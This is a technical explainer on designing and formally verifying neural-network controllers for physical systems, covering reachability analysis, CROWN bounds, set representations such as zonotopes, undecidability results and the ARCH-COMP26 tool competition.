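# Designing learned controllers to be verifiable, and what it costs in capability

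## Learned controllers and what it means to verify them

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that steers a physical or simulated system and is trained rather than written by hand. Learned controllers balance pendulums, fly quadrotors and dock simulated spacecraft. Formally verifying one means using software to prove mathematically that the controller and the system it steers will together meet a stated requirement from every starting point in a stated range.

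*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of method as a compromise, because systems that reason with explicit symbols are often easier to inspect and verify, while machine-learned ones usually scale better. An engineer who wants both can design the controller to be verifiable from the start, for example by using a smoother or smaller network, building the controller from explicit pieces, training it in a way that makes proofs easier, or pairing an unproved controller with a proven backup that can take over. All of these approaches may sacrifice some capability. How much they sacrifice, and whether they must sacrifice any, depends on what counts as verified and what counts as a loss.

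### One car following another

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car in front gets close. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) specifies a version that researchers use to compare verification tools, and it is small enough to write out.

The plant, which is the engineer's word for the system under control, consists of two cars on a straight road. Six numbers describe it at any moment (its state dimension is six): the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car. Each car obeys

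x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where the prime marks a rate of change and c is the acceleration that the driver or controller commands. The third equation makes the real acceleration follow the command with a lag of about half a second, and its small last term is air drag.

The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two cars. Its only output is the command c. The neurons apply the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This makes the whole network piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs can be divided into regions within which the output follows a single linear formula.

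Every 0.1 seconds the controller reads the state and sets c, and the car holds that value until the next reading. This cycle is one control step. The plant and controller form a closed loop, each one's output feeding the other, and the proof has to cover the whole loop because a single network output is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a car may already be going too fast for any braking to prevent a later crash, so the mistake can lie many steps before the violation.

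A specification is the precise statement to prove, and it often pairs an assumption with a guarantee. In the cruise-control case, the assumption is that the leading car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along it at 30 to 30.2 m/s. It also includes that neither car is accelerating at the start and that the leader then brakes with a command of −2 m/s². The guarantee is that for the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the gap never drops below 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. At 30 m/s, that minimum gap is 52 metres.

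A proof guarantees only what its specification states, and this specification is easy to meet. By the equations, a controller that ignored the leader and held its speed would pass, because the gap after five seconds is still about 67 metres even from the worst permitted start. The same controller would break the distance rule before the seventh second and hit the leader a little after the tenth.

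The proof also depends on the plant's equations being right. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, trained a cruise-control network of the same size on a model without friction. In that model, the network kept its distance as long as the lead car started fast enough. When they added a small friction term to the model, the network broke the specification in every case they tried.

### Where the controller comes from

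Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. An engineer writes a function that gives each step a numerical score, called the reward. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its network to raise the return, the total reward over a task. For cruise control, the reward might rise with progress along the road and fall steeply when the gap to the car ahead gets short. Kresse and colleagues note that optimising a reward this way brings no formal guarantee. A rare crash can have little effect on an average over thousands of good runs.

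The other common route is imitation, in which a network learns to copy an existing controller. The teacher can be a person, but it is often model predictive control (MPC). At every control step, MPC searches for the best sequence of actions over a limited time ahead and applies only the first. It can work very well but takes a lot of computing. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes a remedy in which engineers run the MPC offline, collect pairs of states and actions, and fit a network to them. The copy is often much faster than the original and takes the same time at every step. Several of the networks in the tool competition learned from an MPC.

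A network trained to imitate a teacher controller does not automatically inherit the teacher's guarantees. Training usually minimises the squared difference between the network's action and the teacher's, averaged over the examples, so a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in states the examples barely cover. A proof needs a bound on the largest difference in any state, so *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the worst-case error as the quantity to verify.

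### Why test runs fall short

The obvious way to check a controller is to run the closed loop from many starting states. In the cruise-control scenario, four of the starting numbers can vary, so a grid with 100 values for each takes 100 million runs, which a fast computer can manage. The competition's quadrotor has six uncertain starting numbers, so the same grid takes a trillion runs. Neither grid checks the starting states between its points.

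Covering those gaps requires knowing how quickly behaviour can change from one start to its neighbour. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. With a constant of 3, inputs 0.1 apart give outputs at most 0.3 apart. Feedback compounds this factor, so if one control step can multiply a difference by 1.1, 50 steps can multiply it by about 117, and the grid has to be finer to match.

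Random testing can estimate an upper limit on how often a controller fails. If 10,000 runs from randomly drawn starting states all pass, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such states lead to failure. That is good evidence for many purposes, but it applies only to the way the starting states were drawn, and the tests can miss a fault confined to a small set of states.

Engineers can also use falsification, which deliberately searches for the small regions where a controller fails by using optimisation methods to steer simulations towards them. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from verification because a search that finds no failure doesn't guarantee that none exists. But falsification requires much less of the system and can be applied to more realistic ones. In an explainer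 on safety validation, the Stanford AI Lab accepts that nobody can guarantee the safety of complex systems in physical environments in all situations, and proposes measuring whether a system is acceptably safe. This is consistent with verification, which proves one specification about one model of the world. That model can be wrong, as it was when it left out the friction term.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

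Verification works with sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time, from any permitted start. The specification holds if the reachable set contains no state with too short a gap at any moment of the five seconds, including between readings.

Tools can rarely compute this set exactly, so they use an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. Reachability algorithms propagate the over-approximation through the loop step by step. A certificate function makes this stepping unnecessary because its properties prove safety or stability for all time.

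A verification method is sound if it never declares a false specification proved. Over-approximation keeps a method sound, because if the larger set stays clear of the unsafe states then so does everything inside it. The inference does not run backwards. When the larger set touches an unsafe state, the cause may be a real trajectory, or it may be one of the states that cannot occur. Hence a verifier has three possible outcomes, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, label "verified", "falsified" and "unknown":

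- Proved: the specification holds from every permitted starting state.
- Refuted: there is a concrete starting state from which the closed loop breaks the specification.
- Unknown: the tool has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Refutation also needs some care, because simulators make small numerical errors. The developers of CORA, one of the competition's tools, look for a violating run by simulation and count it only after confirming it with set-based bounds.

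How an unknown arises is easiest to see on a toy network with one input and the output

N(x) = x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

The output of N is exactly zero for every x. Suppose the specification is that N stays between −1 and 1 when x does. A crude tool that tracks only the range of each term computes that x lies between −1 and 1 and both max terms lie between 0 and 1, so it can only bound N between −2 and 2. It has to return "unknown" even though the specification is true. If the tool splits the inputs into a negative and a positive half and treats each separately, one of the max terms is zero throughout each half, and the computed range of N shrinks to between −1 and 1. This proves the specification with a little more computation and no change to the network.

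Real tools behave the same way on a larger scale. Li and colleagues describe a verifier that keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or returns an inconclusive result when time runs out. Sasaki and colleagues list controllers that one tool verifies and another leaves unknown, and others that look correct in simulation but that a tool is too imprecise to verify. Changing the method can also reduce the computation needed to verify the same network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) replaces a five-layer cruise controller with a much smaller network, bounds the difference between the two, and does the set computation on the smaller one.

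Calling a controller verifiable is shorthand for saying that a particular tool proves a particular specification about a particular closed loop within a particular time budget. An "unknown" result mainly reflects the limits of the tool. Kresse and colleagues similarly note that, under their definition of certified safety, a certified controller is safe, but failure to certify one does not show that it is unsafe. Better tools will reduce the number of unknowns but not eliminate them. For sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, exact reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

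### What a designer can lose

Capability cost is what a controller loses by being made verifiable. The simplest form is a lower return on the same task. For example, a cruise controller simple enough to verify might brake earlier than necessary, keep a longer gap to the car ahead and arrive later.

A second form is a proof that covers fewer starting states. The proof might succeed when the leader starts 100 to 110 metres along the road but fail when it starts at 90 to 100 metres. The controller may still behave well in the uncovered range, but an operator who insists on proof has to avoid it.

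The third is the loss of tasks that are too hard to specify formally. The specification for a controller that reads a distance from a radar fits on one line. A controller that reads camera images would need a mathematical description of what the camera can see on any permitted road, which is far harder to write. Some requirements can't be stated formally at all, such as "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate", which Farrell and colleagues set beside "avoid collisions with pedestrians". Manganaris and colleagues see a general tension between the strength of a guarantee and the range of specifications, controllers and systems it can apply to. This loss is easy to overlook because benchmarks contain only tasks that somebody managed to specify.

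A verifiable controller can lose capability because of the design constraint itself or because of the limits of current verification tools. Suppose a designer limits how sharply the command may respond to the gap, to 0.1 m/s² per metre, because a gentle response is easier to bound. Then, at fixed speeds, the gap must change by at least 80 metres for the controller to go from no braking to braking at 8 m/s². This follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, so no future tool or training method will change it. Suppose another designer settles for 20 neurons per layer because the verifier runs out of time at 200. If the smaller network drives worse, a faster verifier could remove that loss.

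A measured drop in return does not show which of these it is. Showing that the drop is unavoidable requires a theorem about every controller that obeys the restriction, including those nobody has trained. The undecidability result is not such a theorem, because it only rules out an algorithm that decides the question for all systems. A designer needs just one controller that performs well and has a proof, and can choose it with the proof in mind.

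The capability lost by making a controller verifiable is hard to measure fairly. The verifiable controller and the unconstrained baseline must face the same task with the same control step. Sasaki and colleagues report that one competing tool treats the network as acting continuously instead of about every tenth of a second, and that this can change the verification result. Both controllers also need the same training effort, including the hours spent adjusting settings and the number of repeated runs, since reinforcement learning can give different results from one run to the next. The baseline needs proper tuning, because a poorly tuned one can make it look as if verifiability sacrifices no capability.

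That baseline should also meet the specification as far as tests can tell. A controller that tailgates may well outscore one that keeps its distance, whether or not the latter can be proved safe. The difference in their scores is then due to keeping a distance rather than to the demand for proof.

The last requirement is a completed proof. Researchers sometimes report a proxy instead, such as a smaller Lipschitz constant or tighter bounds on the network's output. These may make a proof easier to complete, but until a tool completes one, the designer has accepted a lower return for a controller whose status is still "unknown".

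## How tools bound everything a controlled system can do

A reachability tool steps through the closed loop like a simulator, but it tracks an over-approximated set of states instead of a single state. Manganaris and colleagues rank this approach as moderately scalable, ahead of methods that check a discrete model of the world and behind certificate functions.

For the cruise controller, the tool repeats one cycle 50 times, once per control step. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, set out the cycle roughly like this:

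1. Start with the current set of states. In the first cycle, this is the set of permitted starting states.
2. Bound the network's output over that set. This gives a set of possible commands c.
3. Pair the states with the commands. The car holds c until the next reading, so the tool treats c as a seventh state number whose rate of change is zero.
4. Push the pairs through the plant equations for 0.1 seconds. This gives one set for the end of the step and another that covers every moment in between.
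5. Check the in-between set against the specification, drop c, and start the next cycle from the end set.

Steps 2 to 4 can each return a set that is too large, and the next cycle then starts from the excess.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, then applies the ReLU function, which returns max(0, z). If the bounds are linear formulas, the weighted sum causes no error, because a weighted sum of linear formulas is also linear, but the ReLU is harder to bound.

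Suppose the tool has worked out that z lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the neuron simply returns z. If u is zero or less, it returns zero. Both are linear, so the tool loses nothing. The neuron is undecided only when l is negative and u is positive, because then the kink in the ReLU falls inside the range. In that case the tool encloses the function between two straight lines, which is called linear relaxation. Li and colleagues give the lines as

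αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The ReLU's graph is flat up to the origin and then rises at 45 degrees. The upper line joins its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin, and the tool can set its slope. At the origin, the upper line is too high by −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 when z ranges from −1 to 1 but only about 0.09 when z ranges from −0.1 to 1, so a neuron whose range barely crosses zero adds little error.

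A tool can avoid this error by treating the two cases of every undecided neuron separately. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the exact output of a network with v neurons can then consist of up to 2^v convex sets. For the cruise controller's 100 neurons, the limit is more than 10^30. Early closed-loop tools computed exact outputs, but the number of sets grew so quickly over the control steps that the tools had to merge them, often losing a lot of precision.

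The remaining problem is to carry the lines through many layers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which in its usual form works backward from the output. To find an upper bound, CROWN writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear formula in the outputs of the layer before, and CROWN repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs are left. Over a box of inputs, the final formula is largest at a corner, which can be found from the signs of its coefficients.

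The earlier toy network, N(x) = x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), shows what this gains over the bounds of −2 and 2 that came from tracking ranges. For x between −1 and 1, and with α = 1/2, CROWN computes

N(x) ≤ x − x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2,

and the same calculation from below gives −1/2. This proves that N stays between −1 and 1 without any splitting. It works because x is still in the formula at the end, where its contributions can cancel. The slope matters too, since α = 0 would give an upper bound of 1. Later versions of CROWN search for good slopes by gradient descent.

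CROWN needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. Li and colleagues write that the tightest values come from running the same backward pass with each neuron in turn as the output. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) report that the total computation for all the passes grows with the square of the number of layers times the cube of the neurons per layer. Doubling the depth therefore makes the calculation take about four times as long, and doubling the width about eight times.

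The original method also covers the smooth S-shaped activations tanh and sigmoid. Li and colleagues' verifier adds products, quotients and trigonometric functions, so it can bound the plant equations the same way it bounds the network. In the cruise-control example, the plant's only curved term is air drag, 0.0001v². While the speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s, a straight line approximates the drag to within a millionth of a metre per second squared, so nearly all the relaxation error at the start comes from the network.

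### How a bound grows from 1 to 58

Good bounds on the network can still lead to useless bounds on the closed loop. Take a plant with a single state number,

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u,

where k counts the control steps, and the controller u = −x(k). The starting state lies anywhere between −1 and 1.

A simple box method first bounds the action. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does u. Adding the ranges then puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because it allows for x = 1 and u = 1, where the controller would push the state further out, but u is always −1 when x is 1. Substituting u = −x(k) into the plant equation gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so the next state actually lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

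The box method's bound grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, while the true range halves. After ten steps the bound is about 58 and the true limit is about 0.001. The bound grows because the method does not keep track of how the action u depends on the state. A more precise network verifier would not help, because the range it supplies for u is already exact at the first step.

The tool can keep the link between state and action by writing the starting state as a symbol, a, which stands for any number between −1 and 1. The action is then −a, and the next state is a − 0.5a = 0.5a. After ten steps the state is exactly 0.5¹⁰a, or about 0.001a.

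With a real network, CROWN gives the tool two linear formulas that enclose the action, rather than an exact formula. If these are −x − 0.1 and −x + 0.1, the next state is within 0.05 of 0.5x. If the relaxation error stays the same, the bound shrinks towards 0.1 over the following steps. So the loop still looks stable, although the tool can't show that the state settles exactly at zero.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured how much looser the bounds are when the network and the plant are bounded separately. Their plant had two state variables, and their controller was a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons that had learned from an MPC. Over five steps, they compared the area of the computed box with that of the smallest box around simulated runs. When they bounded the network and the plant separately, the excess area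 was 654,556 times the area of the simulated box. When they substituted CROWN's formulas into the plant equations before taking any maximum, it was 1,590 times, and the calculation took 0.017 seconds instead of 0.023.

Jafarpour and colleagues recover some of the dependence differently, for continuous-time plants. They simulate the lower and upper limits of a box, which takes twice as many state variables as the plant has. The upper limit of x can rise only if some state on that side of the box is moving outward. In the example above, every state on the upper side has x = 1, so u = −1 and the limit falls. Their tightest variant for ReLU networks reruns CROWN on each side of the box. For a plant with n state variables, this takes 2n runs per integration step, while the faster variants need one.

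### Shapes for storing a set

Even if the tool handles the action perfectly, it has to store the resulting states in some shape. A box stores the range of each state number separately, which can cause the same kind of growth. For example, a plant's state might consist of two numbers and rotate 45 degrees around the origin at each step, as an ideal frictionless oscillator's does when sampled eight times per cycle. After eight steps, every state is back where it began. But the smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide. A tool that stores a box after each step enlarges the square this way eight times and ends with one 16 times as wide as the original.

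Tools use several other shapes to prevent this:

| Shape | What it records | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Box | The range of each state number | Loses all relations between state numbers |
| Zonotope | Linear relations | Always convex and symmetric, and gains terms at undecided neurons |
| Star set | Linear relations and inequalities | Always convex, and finding a range takes an optimisation problem |
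| Taylor model | Polynomial relations, with a box for the error | Needs smooth functions, and the error box can grow quickly |
| Polynomial zonotope | Polynomial relations, with a zonotope for the error | Gains many terms, which the tool must keep trimming |

A zonotope consists of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q,

where c is the centre, the vectors g are the generators and each factor β can take any value between −1 and 1. To turn or stretch a zonotope, the tool only has to multiply c and the generators by a matrix. The turning square therefore stays exact. The factors do the same job as the symbol a in the earlier example: if the sets of states and actions share a factor, the tool can tell which action belongs to which state. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, build their method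 around preserving such links between network and plant over the long term.

Each undecided neuron adds a generator to the zonotope, because the tool replaces the neuron's ReLU with a sloping line plus or minus an error, and each error needs its own generator. The cruise controller could add up to 5,000 generators over 50 steps. Tools limit the number by merging generators, which loses some of the links again.

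A star set also combines a centre with a list of vectors, but it can constrain the coefficients with any linear inequalities. It can therefore represent the triangle formed by the upper line and the two arms of the ReLU, which is the tightest convex shape around one undecided neuron. Constrained zonotopes get similar flexibility by adding linear equations between the coefficients. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses them to compute both exact and over-approximated reachable sets for linear plants.

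All of these shapes are convex, meaning that they contain the straight segment between any two of their points, but true reachable sets often bend. For example, the points (a, a²) form an arc, and a convex set that contains the arc must also contain the area between the arc and the straight line joining its ends. A polynomial zonotope can represent the arc exactly because it allows powers and products of the factors. Kochdumper and colleagues use this to replace an undecided ReLU with a parabola instead of a line. When z ranges from −1 to 1, one choice of parabola is (z + 1)²/4, which has an error band 0.25 tall, compared with 0.5 for the zonotope's straight line. The drawback is that squaring a sum of 20 terms produces 210 new ones.

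Taylor models also use polynomials, but they enclose the error in a box, which doesn't record how the error depends on other quantities. Kochdumper and colleagues attribute the slowness of two rival tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, to the growth of this error. On a cruise-control loop with a tanh network, those tools took 1,512 and 312 seconds, and polynomial zonotopes took 2. The rivals' times came from earlier papers, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap. On a ReLU version of the problem, an older tool that combines zonotopes with Taylor models took 1 second, and polynomial zonotopes took 2.

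The choice of polynomial matters as well as the choice of shape. A Taylor expansion is very accurate near the point it is built around, but a reachability tool needs accuracy across a whole set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) illustrates the problem with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its expansion around zero begins 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴, and at x = 1 each term is 25 times as large as the one before. With terms up to x¹⁰, the enclosure is about 30 million times too wide. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the whole interval at once, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the function's true range.

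Xie and Alanwar then compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in an otherwise identical tool. In one test, on an oscillator whose damping depends on a sharp sigmoid, both versions began from the same starting set. The Taylor version's enclosure was 2.7 times the size of the Chebyshev version's by step 17 and 30 times by step 21, after which the Taylor calculation failed. The growth accelerates because the polynomial fits worse over a wider set, which makes the next set wider still. The Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved a result that the Taylor version had left unknown.

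The average benefit was much smaller than in that case. The widest starting set that the tool could certify for this family of oscillators grew by only 9 to 16 per cent. The gain was 5 per cent for a cruise controller with a tanh network, and zero for a ReLU controller. The proofs cover only a standard step-by-step approximation of the plant. Covering its continuous motion would require two further error sets.

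### Cutting the set into pieces

When the bounds are still too loose, the tool can split the set of states into smaller pieces. The straight lines fit better on each piece, and fewer neurons are undecided. Splitting the toy network's inputs at zero decides both ReLUs in each half, so CROWN computes an output of exactly zero.

In Everett and colleagues' experiment, splitting the starting set into 16 pieces cut the excess area from 1,590 times the simulated box to 34 times and took 0.26 seconds. They also tried semidefinite programming, a tighter but much slower form of relaxation. Without splitting, it left an excess of 207 times and took 43 seconds, so many quick calculations worked better here than one precise one. Semidefinite programming with 16 pieces reduced the excess to 12 times but took 11 minutes.

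Splitting the starting set works well in two dimensions, but halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2^n pieces. The cruise controller's starting set has four uncertain numbers, so one round of halving gives 16 pieces and two give 256. With 12 uncertain numbers, the first round gives 4,096 pieces and the second nearly 17 million. Li and colleagues' verifier can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, which is enough to halve every side once in about 15 dimensions.

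Researchers therefore try to cut only where it helps. CROWN's final formula has a coefficient for each input, and Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the side for which the coefficient times the width is largest, so a long side that hardly affects the result usually stays whole. Everett and colleagues also use simulated runs as a guide, repeatedly halving the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states.

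The timing of the splits also matters. In the example where the bound grew to 58, suppose the box method splits the starting range once and then follows each piece for ten steps. Each piece still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so getting the final bound down to 0.1 takes about 580 pieces, or about 33,000 for twenty steps. If the method instead gathers the states into one range after every step and splits that range into four, the bound shrinks by a quarter each time and falls below 0.06 after ten steps. Jafarpour and colleagues re-split at every step. But with more state numbers, gathering the pieces into one box loses the relations between them, and numbers that were certain at the start may need splitting later.

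Splitting also helps with the reverse question of which starting states are sure to reach a given target. A tool can't run a ReLU network backward, because an output of zero could have come from any negative input. Everett and colleagues first find a box around all states from which some permitted action reaches the target. They then bound the network's output over that box and keep only the states from which every action within the bounds reaches the target. Here a loose bound makes the computed set too small instead of too large. When they divided the search region coarsely, the set had gaps, and a finer grid filled most of them.

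### Bounding several steps at once

A tool can store a set after every control step, or it can chain several steps into one formula, in which network and plant alternate, and bound the final state directly from the starting set. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, call the first approach recursive analysis and the second one-shot analysis. One-shot analysis does not fit the intermediate states into a box or other simple shape, so errors from that fitting cannot accumulate.

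Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive ones for a broad class of verifiers. These verifiers, which include CROWN's backward pass, describe each layer with its own constraints and then find the worst case under all of them together. They show that any combination of values that satisfies the one-shot constraints also satisfies the recursive ones. The recursive analysis allows extra combinations because it lets each intermediate state be any point in the stored set, so its worst case is at least as bad.

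The theorem does not cover every method. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample using a variant that passes linear bounds forward from the inputs, which gave a looser result in one shot than recursively. Chaining the steps does not tighten plain ranges either. In the one-dimensional example, adding the ranges of x and 0.5u through ten chained steps still gives 58.

Their main experiment used a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables and a control step of 0.05 seconds. A single ReLU network with two layers of 100 neurons modelled the cart and its MPC together, so the bounds apply to that network and not directly to the cart. Both analyses used the triangle relaxation. The recursive boxes became far too wide to be informative within eight steps, while the one-shot bounds were still informative after 30. But one-shot analysis took 161.3 seconds for the first eight steps, compared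 with 3.1 seconds for recursive analysis. It is slower because the chained formula gets longer with every step, and the tool has to analyse it again for each step that needs a bound.

A second experiment used separate networks for the cart and its controller, added disturbances, and used CROWN's looser linear bounds. One-shot analysis was again tighter, but both methods became too conservative after three steps. One-shot analysis avoids the error from storing intermediate sets, but not the error from relaxing the neurons.

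Chen and colleagues recommend chaining as many steps as time and memory allow. Using a more detailed shape for the stored set also brings the recursive bounds closer to the one-shot ones, as they found when they enclosed an oscillator's states with eight planes instead of four. A tool could combine the two ideas by covering the cruise controller's 50 steps in ten blocks of five and storing a detailed set only between blocks.

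## How far the tools reach as networks, horizons and state dimensions grow

Some limits on verification are mathematical, and no better tool will remove them. One such limit applies even to a ReLU network by itself, with no plant and no repeated control steps. The problem is to decide whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output, where linear inequalities describe both the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, recount that Guy Katz and colleagues showed this problem to be NP-complete, and that Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of the proof. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could quickly find one in every case where one exists would also give fast solutions to many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which most researchers believe no fast general method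 exists.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. A tool can still be fast on particular networks, so designing a network with the tool in mind can help.

### What is undecidable about the closed loop

In a closed loop, the network runs repeatedly on states that its own earlier outputs helped to produce. Schilling and Zimmermann consider a ReLU network controlling a plant that moves in discrete steps, and ask whether the loop can get from some state in one set to some state in another in any number of steps, when both sets are described by linear inequalities. They prove that this problem is undecidable. Earlier work had shown this for sufficiently complicated plants with no controller, but the new theorem holds even when the plant only stores the network's output as the next state.

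The proof turns the loop into a simple computer called a two-counter machine. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether it ever stops. The state of the loop is three numbers: the current line p and the two counters. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, so the network has to detect which line it is on. For line number ℓ, ReLUs can do this with

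h = max(0, p − ℓ + 1),  a = max(0, h − 2 max(0, h − 1)).

When p is a whole number, a is 1 if p equals ℓ and 0 otherwise. Other small groups of neurons use a to switch on the right instruction. The program stops exactly when the loop reaches a state with the last line number, so an algorithm that could always decide reachability could also decide whether programs stop.

The proof uses small networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the loop starts from a single known state. One hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow with the program. Choosing a shallow network or a simple plant is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem.

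The theorem depends on allowing any number of steps, so it does not apply when there is a deadline. Schilling and Zimmermann show this indirectly, by proving that the problem is semi-decidable for a class of plants that includes multi-mode linear maps. These maps have a finite number of modes, each with its own linear update, and linear inequalities determine which mode comes next. Simple models of adaptive cruise control fit this description. For these plants, an algorithm can check whether the target is reachable in zero steps, then in one step, then in two, and each check finishes. If the target is reachable, the algorithm eventually detects this, and otherwise it runs forever. When the target is the unsafe set, the algorithm therefore detects every unsafe loop eventually but may never confirm that a safe loop is safe. With a limit of 50 steps, the algorithm always finishes and determines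 whether the target is reachable within that limit.

Practical tools usually work to a deadline, so what stops them is the growth of errors and computing time.

### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same 64-core server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN's linear bounds, while JuliaReach uses zonotopes. CROWN-Reach also splits the starting set. immrax bounds a set by simulating a single trajectory of a larger system, and was entered in only six instances.

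Counting the different versions of some benchmarks, there are 23 instances, and at least one tool settled 21 of them by proof or counterexample. CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and a spacecraft docking task remain open, at least for their full starting sets. A few of the 21 are easier than the original problem. In the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, for example, the pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step, but the tools fixed a rule for choosing one, so their proofs do not cover every choice the pilot could make.

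The networks were small. Sasaki and colleagues note that none had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table gives results and proof times for six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | State dimension | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
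| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The results barely changed between 2025 and 2026. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier round, which used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware. In that round, CORA took 30 seconds on the quadrotor and CROWN-Reach took 3,485. CORA failed on docking in both years. The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its time for one double-pendulum proof fell from 40 minutes to 14, but it still could not solve the open problems.

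Small differences in how a tool models a benchmark can also reverse the result. The single-pendulum specification requires the pendulum's angle to be between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that a controller updating every 0.05 seconds meets this requirement. The immrax developers assumed that the controller responds continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches this range too late. Neither result is wrong, because they concern different closed loops. The attitude-control result is less clear, because Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a refutation but describe it in their text as a proof.

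### More state variables

The quadrotor is the largest plant for which any of the tools completed a proof. Twelve numbers describe its position, velocity, angles and rates of rotation. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Within a five-second horizon, the controller must bring the quadrotor's altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there.

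CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full starting set, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. JuliaReach succeeded when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide, from −0.004 to 0.004, which shrank the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

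One tool can handle 12 state variables that another can barely handle, with the same network and specification. The difference must come from the methods, and probably from how well each one stores the links between state variables over 50 steps. The competition's other 12-state plant, an airplane, doesn't show how proofs scale, because its controller is faulty and the tools needed only to find one bad run. Three tools each did so in less than seven seconds.

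Plants with far more state variables can be easy to analyze if their equations are linear. Everett and colleagues trained a neural network controller for a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three control inputs. Their method computed reachable sets for all the state variables in about 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

Linearity explains most of this. With a linear plant, CROWN's linear formulas for the action give linear formulas for the next state, so computing the 540 upper and lower limits for 270 variables takes little work at each step. The quadrotor's equations contain products of sines, cosines and velocities. A tool has to enclose each product over the current set of states, and the enclosure gets looser as the set gets wider. Everett and colleagues saw this with an oscillator that has only two state variables but a cubed term in its equation.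 Their bounds on it over six steps were looser than those for their linear plants.

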